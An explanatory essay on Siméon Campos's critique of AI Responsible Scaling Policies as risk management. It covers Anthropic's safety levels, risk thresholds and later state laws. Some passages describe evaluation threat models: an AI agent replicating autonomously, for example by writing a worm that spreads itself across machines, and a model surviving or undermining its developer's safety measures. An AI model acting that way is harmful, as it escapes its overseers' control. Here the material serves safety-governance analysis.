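# Siméon Campos's critique of Responsible Scaling Policies as risk management

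## What was Campos criticising, and by what standard?

A Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a published policy in which an AI developer states which protections it would require before continuing to develop or deploy models with given capabilities. "Scaling" means making AI systems more capable, through more computing power in training or better methods. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted the first RSP in September 2023. A week later ARC Evals, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a general proposal for such policies and argued for their wide adoption. In October Siméon Campos criticised both in "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong", a post on LessWrong, an internet forum where AI safety researchers debate. He argued that the new policies lacked basic parts of the established discipline of risk management.

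Campos founded SaferAI, an organisation that works on auditing and risk management for general-purpose AI. He is also a technical expert at ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC, the international and European standards bodies, according to his OECD.AI profile, *Siméon Campos*. He works there on risk-management standards for AI, particularly large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots), according to the Foresight Institute's *Simeon Campos*. His SaferAI colleague James Gealy co-leads the project to write a European standard on AI risk management, according to the AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy*. So Campos knew the standards from working on them, and had a professional interest in seeing companies use them.

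### The order of events

Anthropic (2023) put version 1.0 of its policy into effect on 19 September. The company thanked ARC Evals for its advice and described its commitments as "in the spirit of" a framework that ARC Evals and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano were developing. That framework was published a week later, on 26 September, as METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. (ARC Evals took the name METR that December, when it became an independent nonprofit.) Anthropic could adopt its policy first because the two organisations had been working together.

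The first prominent defence of RSPs was Evan Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right*, published on 14 October 2023. Hubinger was a research scientist at Anthropic and had helped to draft the company's policy. He was answering people who wanted a pause in AI development, and he thought their demand was too vague for any company or government to act on. He argued that anyone who asks for a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and should campaign to have that condition written into RSPs.

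Christiano followed on 24 October with *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He was also responding to existing doubts, in this case about how voluntary policies relate to law. He said he would welcome criticism focused on concrete ways in which RSPs fail to manage risk. Campos's post appeared the next day.

On 27 October came Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*. Holden Karnofsky had spent several months helping to get RSPs adopted, and he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company through her. He wrote because people had asked him to say openly whether he favoured a pause. (He did, if the whole world would join it, and he saw RSPs as a good compromise with people who would not.)

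These three posts bear on Campos's argument but were not replies to it. Hubinger and Christiano published before him. Karnofsky wrote two days after him, but was explaining his own position on a pause and did not mention him. The direct reply from Anthropic's side is a comment Hubinger left on Campos's post.

Whether Campos was fair should be judged against the text he read, because ARC Evals revised its proposal on 26 October, the day after his post. It explained that some readers feared the proposal would seem to offer RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, or for an immediate pause if the world could achieve one. A copy on LessWrong, *ARC Evals responsible scaling policies*, appears to preserve the earlier and more confident version. In it, ARC Evals called RSPs "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of major catastrophes, and wrote that adopting one should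 be a strong and reliable signal that a developer "will in fact identify when it's too dangerous to keep scaling". In the revised version, adoption "should ideally be" a signal of how likely the developer is to do so, and ARC Evals added that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. It did not name the readers who had complained, and several people were criticising RSPs that month, so it is unclear how much Campos's post influenced the change.

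### How a Responsible Scaling Policy works

The aim of an RSP is to keep a developer's protective measures ahead of whatever dangerous capabilities its models have. ARC Evals proposed five components:

- *Limits* are the specific observations about a model's capabilities that would indicate that further scaling is, or might well be, unsafe.
- *Protections* are the measures a developer needs in order to contain catastrophic risk, such as security against theft of the model.
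- *Evaluation* is the testing procedure for noticing early signs that a model is approaching a limit.
- *Response* is what the developer does if a model passes a limit before the protections are ready, including a pause in further capability improvements.
- *Accountability* covers the means by which outsiders can check that the developer is keeping its commitments, criticise the policy, and see that nobody changes it in a hurry or out of sight.

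ARC Evals illustrated the scheme with biological weapons. Someone with enough expertise in biology could probably build a dangerous weapon today, and a future language model might spread that expertise by guiding a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols in detail. A developer would therefore commit to testing its models for this ability. Once a model shows the ability strongly, the developer must prevent users, including its own staff, from getting the model's help with bioweapons. It must also have good enough security that no malicious actor can steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and run it without restrictions.

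What a developer must stop doing depends on which protection it lacks. If it cannot prevent misuse, it must not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot prevent theft, it must secure the weights as well as it can and build no more models with such capabilities until its security is sufficient. If both protections are in place, it may carry on. ARC Evals pointed out that the same capabilities would probably bring large benefits to medicine.

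The pause takes effect only if a test comes out badly. This was much of the policy's appeal, because people who expect a catastrophe soon and people who think the worry is premature can both agree to it. ARC Evals conceded that this approach relies heavily on the tests, and that the science behind them was very new. It also suggested that developers include a competitor exception, which would let them continue scaling in some scenarios because less careful rivals were advancing, provided they said openly that their scaling was no longer safe.

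Anthropic's policy turned the general scheme into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level paired a degree of capability with containment measures, which governed whether the company could train and store a model, and deployment measures, which governed whether anyone could use it. ASL-1 was for systems that plainly posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program.

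ASL-2 covered models that show early signs of dangerous capabilities but do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. For example, a model might supply information about bioweapons that a search engine would not find, but too unreliably to be useful. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at this level and thought other leading models of the time belonged there too. The required measures were mostly existing good practice, such as training models to refuse harmful requests and protecting the weights from opportunistic attackers.

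A model reached ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early ability to replicate autonomously. Anthropic quantified the second condition with a planned set of tasks that would take a human specialist roughly two to eight hours to complete. One task was to write a simple worm that spreads a language-model agent across poorly secured machines on a test network. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks triggered ASL-3. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to have security that groups without state backing would be unlikely to defeat, and that states could defeat only at significant expense. Before deploying it, the company had to have world-class experts try and fail to extract catastrophic help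 from it.

Anthropic did not define ASL-4, but promised to do so before first training an ASL-3 model. It likened this approach to "building the airplane while flying it". Its early guess was that an ASL-4 model might be the primary source of national security risk in a major area such as cyberattacks, be able to replicate and survive in the real world unless people made a focused effort to stop it, or greatly boost a malicious AI programme that obtained its weights. The matching protections would probably include security against states, outside audits, and an affirmative case that the model would not try to undermine the company's safety measures.

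To avoid overshooting a level in the middle of a training run, Anthropic would test a model every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computing power the model would have taken to train without any improvement in technique. It set the tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold margin below the level that really worried it. If a model only just missed the trigger at one check, it would grow at most fourfold before the next, so Anthropic should notice with a factor of one and a half to spare, provided it had judged the sixfold margin correctly. If a test triggered before the next level's containment measures were ready, training would stop. It could resume if analysis showed that the test was too cautious and Anthropic had written a better one, or once the next level was defined and its containment measures were in place.

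### The standard he applied

Risk management in other industries follows a fairly uniform cycle. A later paper, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), takes it from a review by Raz and Hillson, who found five steps common to most industries. An organisation first plans, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable. It then identifies what could go wrong, and analyses how likely and how bad each outcome would be. Next it treats the risks by choosing and carrying out measures against them. Finally, it monitors whether the measures work and whether the risks have changed. ISO 31000, the general international guideline on risk management, also includes recording and reporting the results, and ISO/IEC 23894 adapts that guideline to AI.

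Setting the acceptable level of risk first matters most for the dispute over RSPs, because an organisation can then compare every later estimate with that level. Without such a level, it can list dangers and take sensible precautions against each, but it cannot tell when the precautions are enough.

Nuclear regulation shows what fixing the level looks like. Under the CNSC's *REGDOC-2.5.2, Design of Reactor Facilities, Version 2*, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's requirements for new water-cooled reactors, the combined frequency of all event sequences that can lead to significant damage to the reactor core "shall be less than" 10⁻⁵ per reactor year, or one in 100,000. An applicant has to demonstrate this by a probabilistic safety assessment, in which engineers trace each way an accident could unfold and estimate how often it would happen. In simplified form the requirement is

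f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + fₙpₙ < 10⁻⁵ per reactor year,

where each f is the yearly frequency of some initiating fault and each p is the probability that the safety systems then fail to prevent core damage. To take invented numbers, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor years and emergency cooling fails once in 1,000 such breaks, that sequence contributes 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the whole allowance. If all the sequences together came to 3 × 10⁻⁵, the design would not meet the goal, and the engineers would have to add a backup system or otherwise bring the total down.

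The CNSC sets stricter limits for more harmful accidents. For those that release enough radioactive material to force long-term relocation of the population, the limit is ten times lower, at 10⁻⁶ per reactor year. Applying these limits still takes judgement, and the regulator warns that adding deliberately pessimistic estimates for external hazards to the other figures can give a misleading total. But everyone involved knows what number the design has to meet, and the regulator chose that number, not the company that wants to build the reactor.

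A risk threshold is a limit on harm itself, stated as a likelihood and a severity. The triggers in an RSP are capability thresholds, meaning test results or abilities that call for stronger protections. Campos and colleagues give an example of a risk threshold for AI: no more than a 10% chance per year that an LLM enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A developer would start from that limit and work out which capabilities it could allow and which protections it would need. In 2023, Anthropic started from capabilities instead. It defined the severity of the catastrophe it had in mind as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it didn't say what likelihood it would accept, and it acknowledged that people still disagreed about what increase in risk is meaningful.

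Campos argued that RSPs, as ARC Evals proposed them and Anthropic adopted them, omit core steps of the risk-management cycle, and that their authors presented the risks too reassuringly. He also thought the policies would probably do harm unless their authors changed them, because policymakers might mistake them for adequate risk management and settle for weak rules.

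## Do RSPs leave out essential parts of risk management?

Campos's first objection was that RSPs set capability thresholds without risk thresholds, so a developer never states how much risk is acceptable. If a policy calls it "unlikely" that a model will escape its developer's control, one reader could take that to mean 1 in 10 and another 1 in 1,000. If ten models each ran for a year at those odds, the chance of at least one escape would be about 65% on the first reading and about 1% on the second. Because the word allows both readings, nobody can check whether the company chose the right limit or kept to it. Anthropic's 2023 policy had this problem because it required security that attackers without state backing were "unlikely" to defeat.

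As a test, Campos proposed that an independent panel of experts publish its estimates of how likely an ASL-3 system is to be stolen, to be misused and to cause an accident. Readers could then decide whether those risks were acceptable.

His second objection was that RSPs include no systematic search for risks. Passing the tests shows at most that a model lacks the abilities they cover, and is no evidence about dangers that nobody thought to list.

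### Do the standards ask for numbers?

ISO 31000 gives the first objection less support than one might expect. Likelihood and severity can be expressed as figures, ranges or categories such as "likely" and "severe", according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) that cites the companion standard on risk assessment techniques. The paper adds that regulators very rarely settle for categories. So the demand for a number comes from the practice of nuclear and aviation regulators, and a company could follow the general ISO guidance without one.

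However, the guidance recommends more than RSPs contained. Under ISO/IEC 23894, an organisation should consider how to define and measure consequences and likelihood, how to keep those measurements consistent, and how to treat several risks in combination. This summary comes from *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led comparison of international standards with the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. A company that wrote "unlikely" would have gone some way towards meeting this guidance only if it also defined the term, for example as "less than once in a hundred years".

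Two years after Campos's post, the Oxford comparison found much the same gaps. The companies' thresholds were mostly qualitative and only implicitly connected to risk, and the companies seldom explained how they had chosen them. It was also unclear whether two thresholds at the same level, say for biological weapons and automated AI research, represented the same amount of risk. The standards describe a procedure for finding risks, but the companies mostly began from a fixed list. Meta was a partial exception, since it held workshops with outside experts to look for new threats. Campos was one of the comparison's 23 authors, so it is not an independent assessment of his critique, but anyone can check the findings against the companies' published policies.

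The comparison also criticized the standards for being abstract, for not being written with frontier AI in mind, and for relying on committees that revise them too slowly to keep up with it. Company policies include some useful practices that rarely or never appear in the general standards, such as testing by outsiders and a quick first check that triggers a deeper evaluation.

ISO 31000 may also have been the wrong standard to invoke. It defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, good or bad, on an organisation's objectives, whereas ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. For this reason, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, kept ISO 31000's sequence of steps but took most of their content from Guide 51. Campos himself called the ISO standards insufficient for AI. He seems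 to have meant that RSPs fell short even of a generic minimum, and they did on likelihood and on the search for risks.

### How much risk other industries accept

A developer that wanted a number could look at what regulators tolerate elsewhere. Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) did this in *Responsible Scaling*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They used a 2016 survey of limits on accidents that kill at least 1,000 people, which is how they understood Anthropic to define a catastrophe. The highest tolerable frequencies ranged from 0.01% to 0.00000001% a year, depending on the country and industry. The levels regulators regard as broadly acceptable were generally a hundred times lower.

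Anthropic had not stated a likelihood, so the IAPS researchers inferred one. Anthropic had tentatively set the ASL-4 threshold for misuse at the point where AI would pose about as much risk in some field as already existed without it. If the existing risk of a biological catastrophe is about 1% a year, as one estimate put it, a model could add nearly 1% a year without counting as ASL-4. That added risk is a hundred times the loosest limit in the survey. The researchers concluded that Anthropic's thresholds "probably exceed" the range used elsewhere. They suggested, very tentatively, that companies place the ASL-4 threshold within that range and the ASL-3 threshold a hundred times lower, and they accepted the use of qualitative thresholds as well.

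The figures are only roughly comparable. IAPS measured a model's risk before any protections, while a limit such as Canada's on reactor core damage counts only cases where the safety systems have failed. A developer whose model reached 1% would have to add protections, and a model just below that point would already have the ASL-3 ones. The calculation therefore suggests that Anthropic's trigger may come too late, but it does not show that the company was willing to expose the public to a 1% risk.

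IAPS's second criticism, which doesn't depend on the exact figures, is that a threshold comparing AI with existing risk moves whenever the existing risk moves, and that a company can pick whichever study of the existing risk suits it. Ziosi and colleagues extend this criticism to developers who compare a new model with their own previous model or with a competitor's. If each of ten successive models added 10% to the risk of the one before, every step would look small, but the tenth model would be about 2.6 times as risky as the starting point, an increase that an absolute limit would catch.

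But other industries don't share a single risk limit that AI could copy. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable likelihood of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. Regulators mostly seem to have borrowed their limits from each other, and few have systematically worked out how much risk an activity's benefits justify. Koessler and colleagues think a regulator should ultimately make that judgement for AI.

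### Can anyone estimate the risk?

A risk threshold is useful only if somebody can estimate whether a model is above or below it. Koessler and colleagues regard this as the main argument against relying on such thresholds. There have been few accidents to learn from, researchers understand poorly why AI systems fail, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, who know their models, and governments, who know more about the people who might misuse them. A strict threshold also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. (Karnofsky later described a similar pressure at Anthropic, where finding that a model had crossed one of the higher capability thresholds would have obliged the company to slow down or pause. He did not think that it had led to unreasonable decisions.)

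The GovAI researchers still thought companies should set risk thresholds. They recommended that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that decision to help set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds from day to day. Deciding in advance makes it harder to declare a result acceptable after seeing it. Setting a risk threshold could also make some policies less strict, because a company that asks only whether a capability *could* lead to catastrophe may restrict models that are very unlikely to cause one. This approach is much closer to Campos's position than to the 2023 RSPs, though risk estimates would inform decisions rather than settle them.

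Campos and colleagues proposed their own scheme in 2025. A developer starts with a risk tolerance, ideally one chosen by a regulator, and translates it into pairs of measurements. Each pair combines a measure of danger, such as a model's score on hacking tasks, with a measure of protection, such as how well the developer has secured the model against theft. The risk tolerance and the danger threshold together determine the minimum level of protection. In their hypothetical example, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises, the developer must maintain a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year.

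This has the same "if-then" form as an RSP, but the last part of the sentence adds what the protection is supposed to achieve, which gives a critic something to dispute. According to a footnote to the example, however, establishing such links between capability and risk "remains challenging" with current methods. So in 2023 Campos was asking companies for a step that his own organisation could illustrate only with made-up numbers in 2025.

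SaferAI made a serious attempt at real ones later that year. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Campos was again an author. Each model estimates the expected damage per year as

expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

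The probability of success is itself the product of an attacker's chances of getting through each step of the attack. To take invented numbers, 100 attackers who each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $200,000 of damage per success would cause $20 million of damage a year. If AI let them make 25 attempts each and succeed 6% of the time, these two modest increases would together raise the annual damage by half, to $30 million.

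The researchers first estimated each factor for a world without useful AI, using historical data and expert review. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular benchmark tasks. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, they approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert gave a best guess, a plausible range and a confidence level for every combination of factor and task, discussed the answers with the others, and then estimated again. One scenario could require 50 such estimates per person, so to cover all nine scenarios the researchers used a language model to play five different experts. Finally, they repeatedly took random samples from the estimates to get a distribution for the total damage.

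In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage, but the size of the increase was much less certain. In the ransomware scenario, some of the human experts' estimates of the added risk were more than ten times those of the simulated experts. The human experts also disagreed widely with each other about quantities such as the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues advised against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

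The panel Campos proposed on ASL-3 systems would probably have disagreed by at least as much, because ransomware is common and leaves records, whereas nobody has data on catastrophes caused by AI. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that thresholds be specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to agree on whether a model has crossed them. Estimates that differ tenfold would often fail that test. Even so, a range such as 0.1% to 5% would be more informative than the word "unlikely", and Murray and colleagues argue that publishing figures lets experts find exactly where they disagree.

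In 2026 Ziosi and colleagues, who include two members of SaferAI, still listed as an open question how to define acceptable risk from frontier AI in a way that is tied to actual harm. This makes it hard to describe the omission as a failure to apply a method that was ready for use, as the title of Campos's post implies, though it doesn't excuse a company that makes no attempt to define acceptable risk.

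### Risks that nobody has listed

The search for unknown risks is easier to start because it doesn't require estimating probabilities. Campos and colleagues propose that developers and outside experts examine each model without limiting themselves to a list of known dangers. If they find something serious, the developer should work out how it could lead to harm and revise its thresholds. Their example is a model that can take in very long documents. Its developer might have checked that it learned nothing dangerous about biology in training, but overlooked that a user could now supply the missing knowledge in the prompt.

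A reader of Christiano's post on RSPs had already raised a more general version of this objection in October 2023. The reader asked whether "an unknown unknown causes a catastrophe" would count as a concrete way in which RSPs fail to manage risk, and argued that this possibility was reason enough to stop scaling unless somebody could show that continuing would help with safety. Christiano agreed that unknown risks were a valid basis for concern, but he did not think that critics could "move the burden of proof by fiat". They would have to persuade governments and developers that such a risk could cause a catastrophe before a company stopped scaling, and pointing out the possibility would not be enough. He thought RSPs improved the situation, because a company that says exactly what it will do is easier to criticise than one that promises vaguely to be safe.

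The reader replied that a developer that fixes every problem it knows about is like a student who has seen the exam questions in advance. Good results on the known problems are weak evidence about unknown ones, and the developer is likely to be overconfident.

In part they were discussing different things. Under established risk management the burden falls on whoever wants to build the reactor, so ordinary practice supported Campos and this reader. Christiano was describing a world where no regulator had placed that burden on AI developers, and where someone would first have to win the political argument for doing so. Still, he saw a small but real risk even before ASL-3, and would have voted for a lower threshold or for stricter protections on models already in use.

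They also differed about where most of the risk comes from. Christiano thought there was a well over 90% chance that Anthropic's ASL-3 trigger would come before an irreversible catastrophe. He expected clear warning signs, and thought almost all of the risk came from failing to deal with dangers once they were visible. On that view, a more thorough search for dangers would make little difference, though it would matter a great deal if a substantial share of the risk came from dangers the tests would miss.

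Christiano's figure was the kind of statement Campos wanted, because readers can disagree with it. But it came from one person who had helped develop the idea of RSPs, not from Anthropic's policy. It also allows a chance of several percent that the trigger would come too late. Christiano granted part of the first objection too. He hoped for evaluations with "a clearer relationship to risk" and thought it reasonable to complain that private companies causing a 1% risk of extinction are not being "responsible".

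### What happened when the evidence was unclear

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections. According to Karnofsky, who by then worked at the company on its RSP, it did so because it could no longer make a good enough case that there was a low risk of a model helping people without expertise make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after much work, including a randomised controlled trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky called this the "grey zone" in 2026. He thought it had been a mistake to imagine a single line that a model would visibly cross.

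This case counts somewhat against both sides. The designers of RSPs had expected tests to show when a model became dangerous, and the tests did not. A numerical limit would not have removed the uncertainty either, because the same evidence would have fit estimates both above and below it. However, "low" and "high" have the same defect as "unlikely". Two people could agree that the chance of a catastrophe was 1% a year and disagree about whether to call that low. Without a stated limit, it is hard to tell how much of the grey zone comes from missing evidence and how much from such disagreements.

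The same goes for the Risk Reports that Anthropic introduced in 2026. Karnofsky wrote that a report should describe the current level of risk, whatever it is, and acknowledged that nothing in the text of the policy forces the reports to be good. Where a report calls a risk "very low" without giving a figure or range, readers can't check that judgement, just as they couldn't check "unlikely" in 2023.

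Nor can they simply wait and see whether anything goes wrong. Campos reported informal estimates that an ASL-3 system would carry a 1% to 5% risk of human extinction per year. By late 2026 about a year and a half had passed since Anthropic activated the protections. If the true risk was 1% a year, the probability of getting through that time without a catastrophe was

0.99^1.5 ≈ 98.5%,

and if it was 5% a year, the probability was

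0.95^1.5 ≈ 92.6%.

Survival was likely under both estimates. Someone who began by thinking them equally plausible should now give the lower one a probability of only about 51.5%, up from 50%. At this rate, the lower estimate would become ten times as plausible as the higher one after about 56 years without a catastrophe.

Even this calculation assumes that an ASL-3 system existed from May 2025. Anthropic had not established that its model had reached the ASL-3 capability level, but activated the protections because it could not rule that out. If the first such system came later, the record is shorter and gives even less basis for choosing between the estimates.

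## Would RSPs help or hinder regulation?

These gaps would matter less if governments later closed them through regulation, but Campos thought that RSPs made this less likely. He argued that the name "responsible scaling" implies that scaling will continue and that a company can do it responsibly. He also argued that companies will promote weak RSPs because policymakers cannot easily tell them from strong ones, and that if a weak version becomes law, little time will remain to correct it.

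Campos attributed part of the confusion to the term "RSP", which could mean either ARC Evals' general framework or a particular company's policy. The framework left room for ambitious commitments, but a company could make weak ones under the same name. Defenders could then answer criticism of the company's policy by saying that it was only a first version, or that nobody can expect much of a voluntary measure. In response to the first defense, Campos asked for evidence of any industry that had raised its ambitions within five years. The example he could think of was aviation, which took decades and many crashes. In response to the second, he argued that if a system carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, the word "responsible" misleads policymakers even when the policy is voluntary.

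Campos proposed that companies call the policies voluntary safety commitments, say plainly that they are not a model for law, and point to measures that would be sufficient. He wanted companies to describe more accurately what the policies could achieve, and his proposals would not have changed how they tested or protected their models.

### The dispute over the name

Christiano had conceded part of the point about the name a day before Campos's post. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he wrote that "responsible scaling policy" might not be the right term because it could give people a false sense of security. But he also saw an advantage in companies claiming to act responsibly, because critics can then challenge them to defend the claim. A reader of his post objected that "scaling" assumes scaling will continue, and suggested "responsible training and deployment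 policy" instead, since people know that training and deployment can be done responsibly.

The name "Responsible Scaling Policy" did not spread very far. OpenAI called its version a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind chose Frontier Safety Framework, and US state legislators later settled on "frontier AI framework". So lawmakers did not adopt the term that worried Campos, but the rest of his argument doesn't depend on it.

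### Does political influence run out?

In his comment on Campos's post, Hubinger agreed that existing RSPs were insufficient, but he thought that early rules make stronger ones easier to pass. He traced the disagreement to whether policy windows recur. If a legislature will deal with AI only once in the next ten years, a weak law would use up the only chance, and people who want a strong law should hold out for it. If the legislature returns to the subject every year or two, a weak law is much less of a setback and may make a better one easier to pass.

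Hubinger thought that political influence grows with use, because people who see an advocate succeed come to believe that advocate can get things done. In *RSPs are pauses done right* he cited US presidents, for whom success in Congress tends to bring more success. If influence is instead scarce, advocates should save it for when it matters most. Hubinger also argued that voluntary commitments have historically been one of the best ways to shape regulation. If 80% of companies have committed to a safety standard and the rest are pressing ahead without it, a government can simply make the standard compulsory. He wanted governments to do this with RSPs, and ideally to make them stricter.

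The comparison with presidents only partly supports him. A president who wins a vote gains influence for their own agenda, but when a legislature adopts rules modelled on company policies, the companies may gain influence too, and they could use it to resist stricter rules. The 80% figure also looked optimistic by the start of 2025, when a reader commented on Hubinger's post that that many companies were unlikely to have reasonable RSPs soon. The reader thought that even if they did, the US might not enforce the policies through durable law.

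Christiano made a more cautious case. He expected RSPs to give regulators information about existing practice, build the procedures and experience regulation would need, and make serious precautions seem legitimate. But he said he would have "significant reservations" about RSPs if he thought they would make regulation harder. So he accepted Campos's test but disagreed about the likely result. He said he was not a policy expert and was relying partly on his impression of what people with more expertise believed. He had mostly promoted voluntary RSPs where the most likely alternative seemed to be less action. He also thought that the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer, and that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately.

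Karnofsky likewise thought that regulation was necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than what companies impose on themselves. He acknowledged that governments might see RSPs and decide not to regulate, or simply write them into law, but he considered this danger fairly small. He argued that if strict rules have strong political support, lawmakers will treat the industry's own rules as a minimum, and that without such support, having a conditional pause in industry standards is a major benefit.

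This reasoning assumes that RSPs do not affect support for strict rules, an assumption Campos disputed. A reader of Karnofsky's post gave the example of the British government, which the reader said was looking for something substantial to show voters on AI. A mild measure backed by companies would let the government say it had acted, and could use up support that might have produced a strict one.

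Karnofsky also called RSPs "a robustly good compromise" with people whose views differed from his. Campos replied that this considered only people more optimistic than Karnofsky, since more pessimistic people had objected strongly. Karnofsky confirmed that he had meant people who want less caution, and said that compromising with them was the most likely way to make progress. That may be sound political strategy, but it doesn't address the fear that the compromise will prevent a stronger law.

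On 26 October, ARC Evals (now METR) made an edit describing RSPs as a first step that safety-concerned companies could take themselves, not as something designed for policymakers or as a substitute for regulation. When Campos asked Karnofsky for a clearer statement to this effect in the ARC Evals proposal, Karnofsky pointed to the edit.

The edit gave Campos only part of what he wanted, because ARC Evals still presented RSPs as practice for future rules. ARC Evals hoped that regulators would learn from companies' experience and hire people who had it, though it expected outsiders to seek higher standards than the companies had set.

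### What governments did

Sixteen companies signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024). According to the UK government, each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Each also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below them. This was closer to Campos's position than the RSPs of 2023 were, because the thresholds applied to risk and the promises were titled commitments. But the promises were voluntary, and the companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate".

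In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 GovAI analysis, Williams and Freund found that company frameworks had served as a foundation for the binding rules that followed in the EU AI Act and in California and New York laws. By then, 11 other companies had adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI fills in the details of the Act's provisions. Under the code, companies are expected to write Safety and Security Reports, which are broadly similar in content to Anthropic's Risk Reports.

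The American laws show most directly what legislators did with the idea of an RSP. *California SB 53* (2025) requires developers of the largest models to publish a framework and comply with it if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must describe how they approach ten matters, such as capability thresholds, protections and the use of outside assessors. The first is how they incorporate national and international standards, so the standards that Campos works on could enter company policy this way. But each developer decides how to use those standards and sets its own thresholds.

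SB 53 defines the severity of a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But it describes likelihood only as a "foreseeable and material risk", which is no more precise than "unlikely".

New York and Illinois have adopted nearly the same provisions. The main differences concern audits and starting dates:

| Law | Published framework | Independent audit | Limit on the likelihood of harm | Duty to pause if risk is too high |
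|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | No | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from January 2028 | Yes, every year from January 2028 | No | No |

These laws also make companies' published frameworks enforceable. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the state can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, and up to $3 million for each later violation. A company that wrote a pause into its framework would therefore have a legal reason to carry it out, whereas in 2023 it would mainly have risked embarrassment if it didn't. However, a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the prospect of a fine gives it a reason to promise less in the first place.

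The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds an audit requirement. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, must have access to unredacted documents, and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the report. Illinois was the first state to require such an audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). But the audit doesn't cover whether the framework is good enough. If a company sets its threshold for biological weapons too high and then follows its framework exactly, an auditor could correctly report that it has complied.

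California legislators had earlier supported stricter rules. In 2024 they passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the most powerful models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls SB 53 "much narrower" and describes its approach as "very light-touch". SB 53 once included annual audits from 2030, according to another Assembly analysis, but the final law omits them.

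New York's bill also became milder. The version its legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the law firm Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing changes with the legislature. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as reported in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the amendments brought it into line with California's law. The final version also omitted an audit requirement that appeared in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

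Hubinger was right that governments would build on company policies. Legislators in California and New York gave a reason similar to his. They found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them disclosed enough, so disclosure had to be compulsory.

The states' requirements were modest, though, and Karnofsky's hope that law would be stricter than company policy has not come true there. He wrote in 2026 that nobody had come close to regulation that requires specific ambitious protections, or a pause under certain circumstances. Regulation, he observed, can much more easily require what developers already do than what no developer does yet. This fits the less hopeful of his two cases from 2023, in which political support is weak and company practice is about the best that law can achieve. In one respect the state laws require less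 than companies had already promised, because the Seoul signatories had committed to stop if they could not control the risks.

Some evidence also supports Campos's prediction that companies would promote weak rules. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three state laws' approach as the foundation for a de facto national standard. That approach lets each developer choose its own thresholds. But one of the three laws requires audits, and a company might endorse a modest law because it expects nothing stronger to pass.

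### Would the laws have been stronger without RSPs?

Whether RSPs weakened these laws depends on what states would have passed if RSPs had never existed, and the history is consistent with several answers. Without a model to copy, states might have passed nothing. They might instead have passed something closer to SB 1047. Or they might have passed much the same laws, because the governors would have had the same objections.

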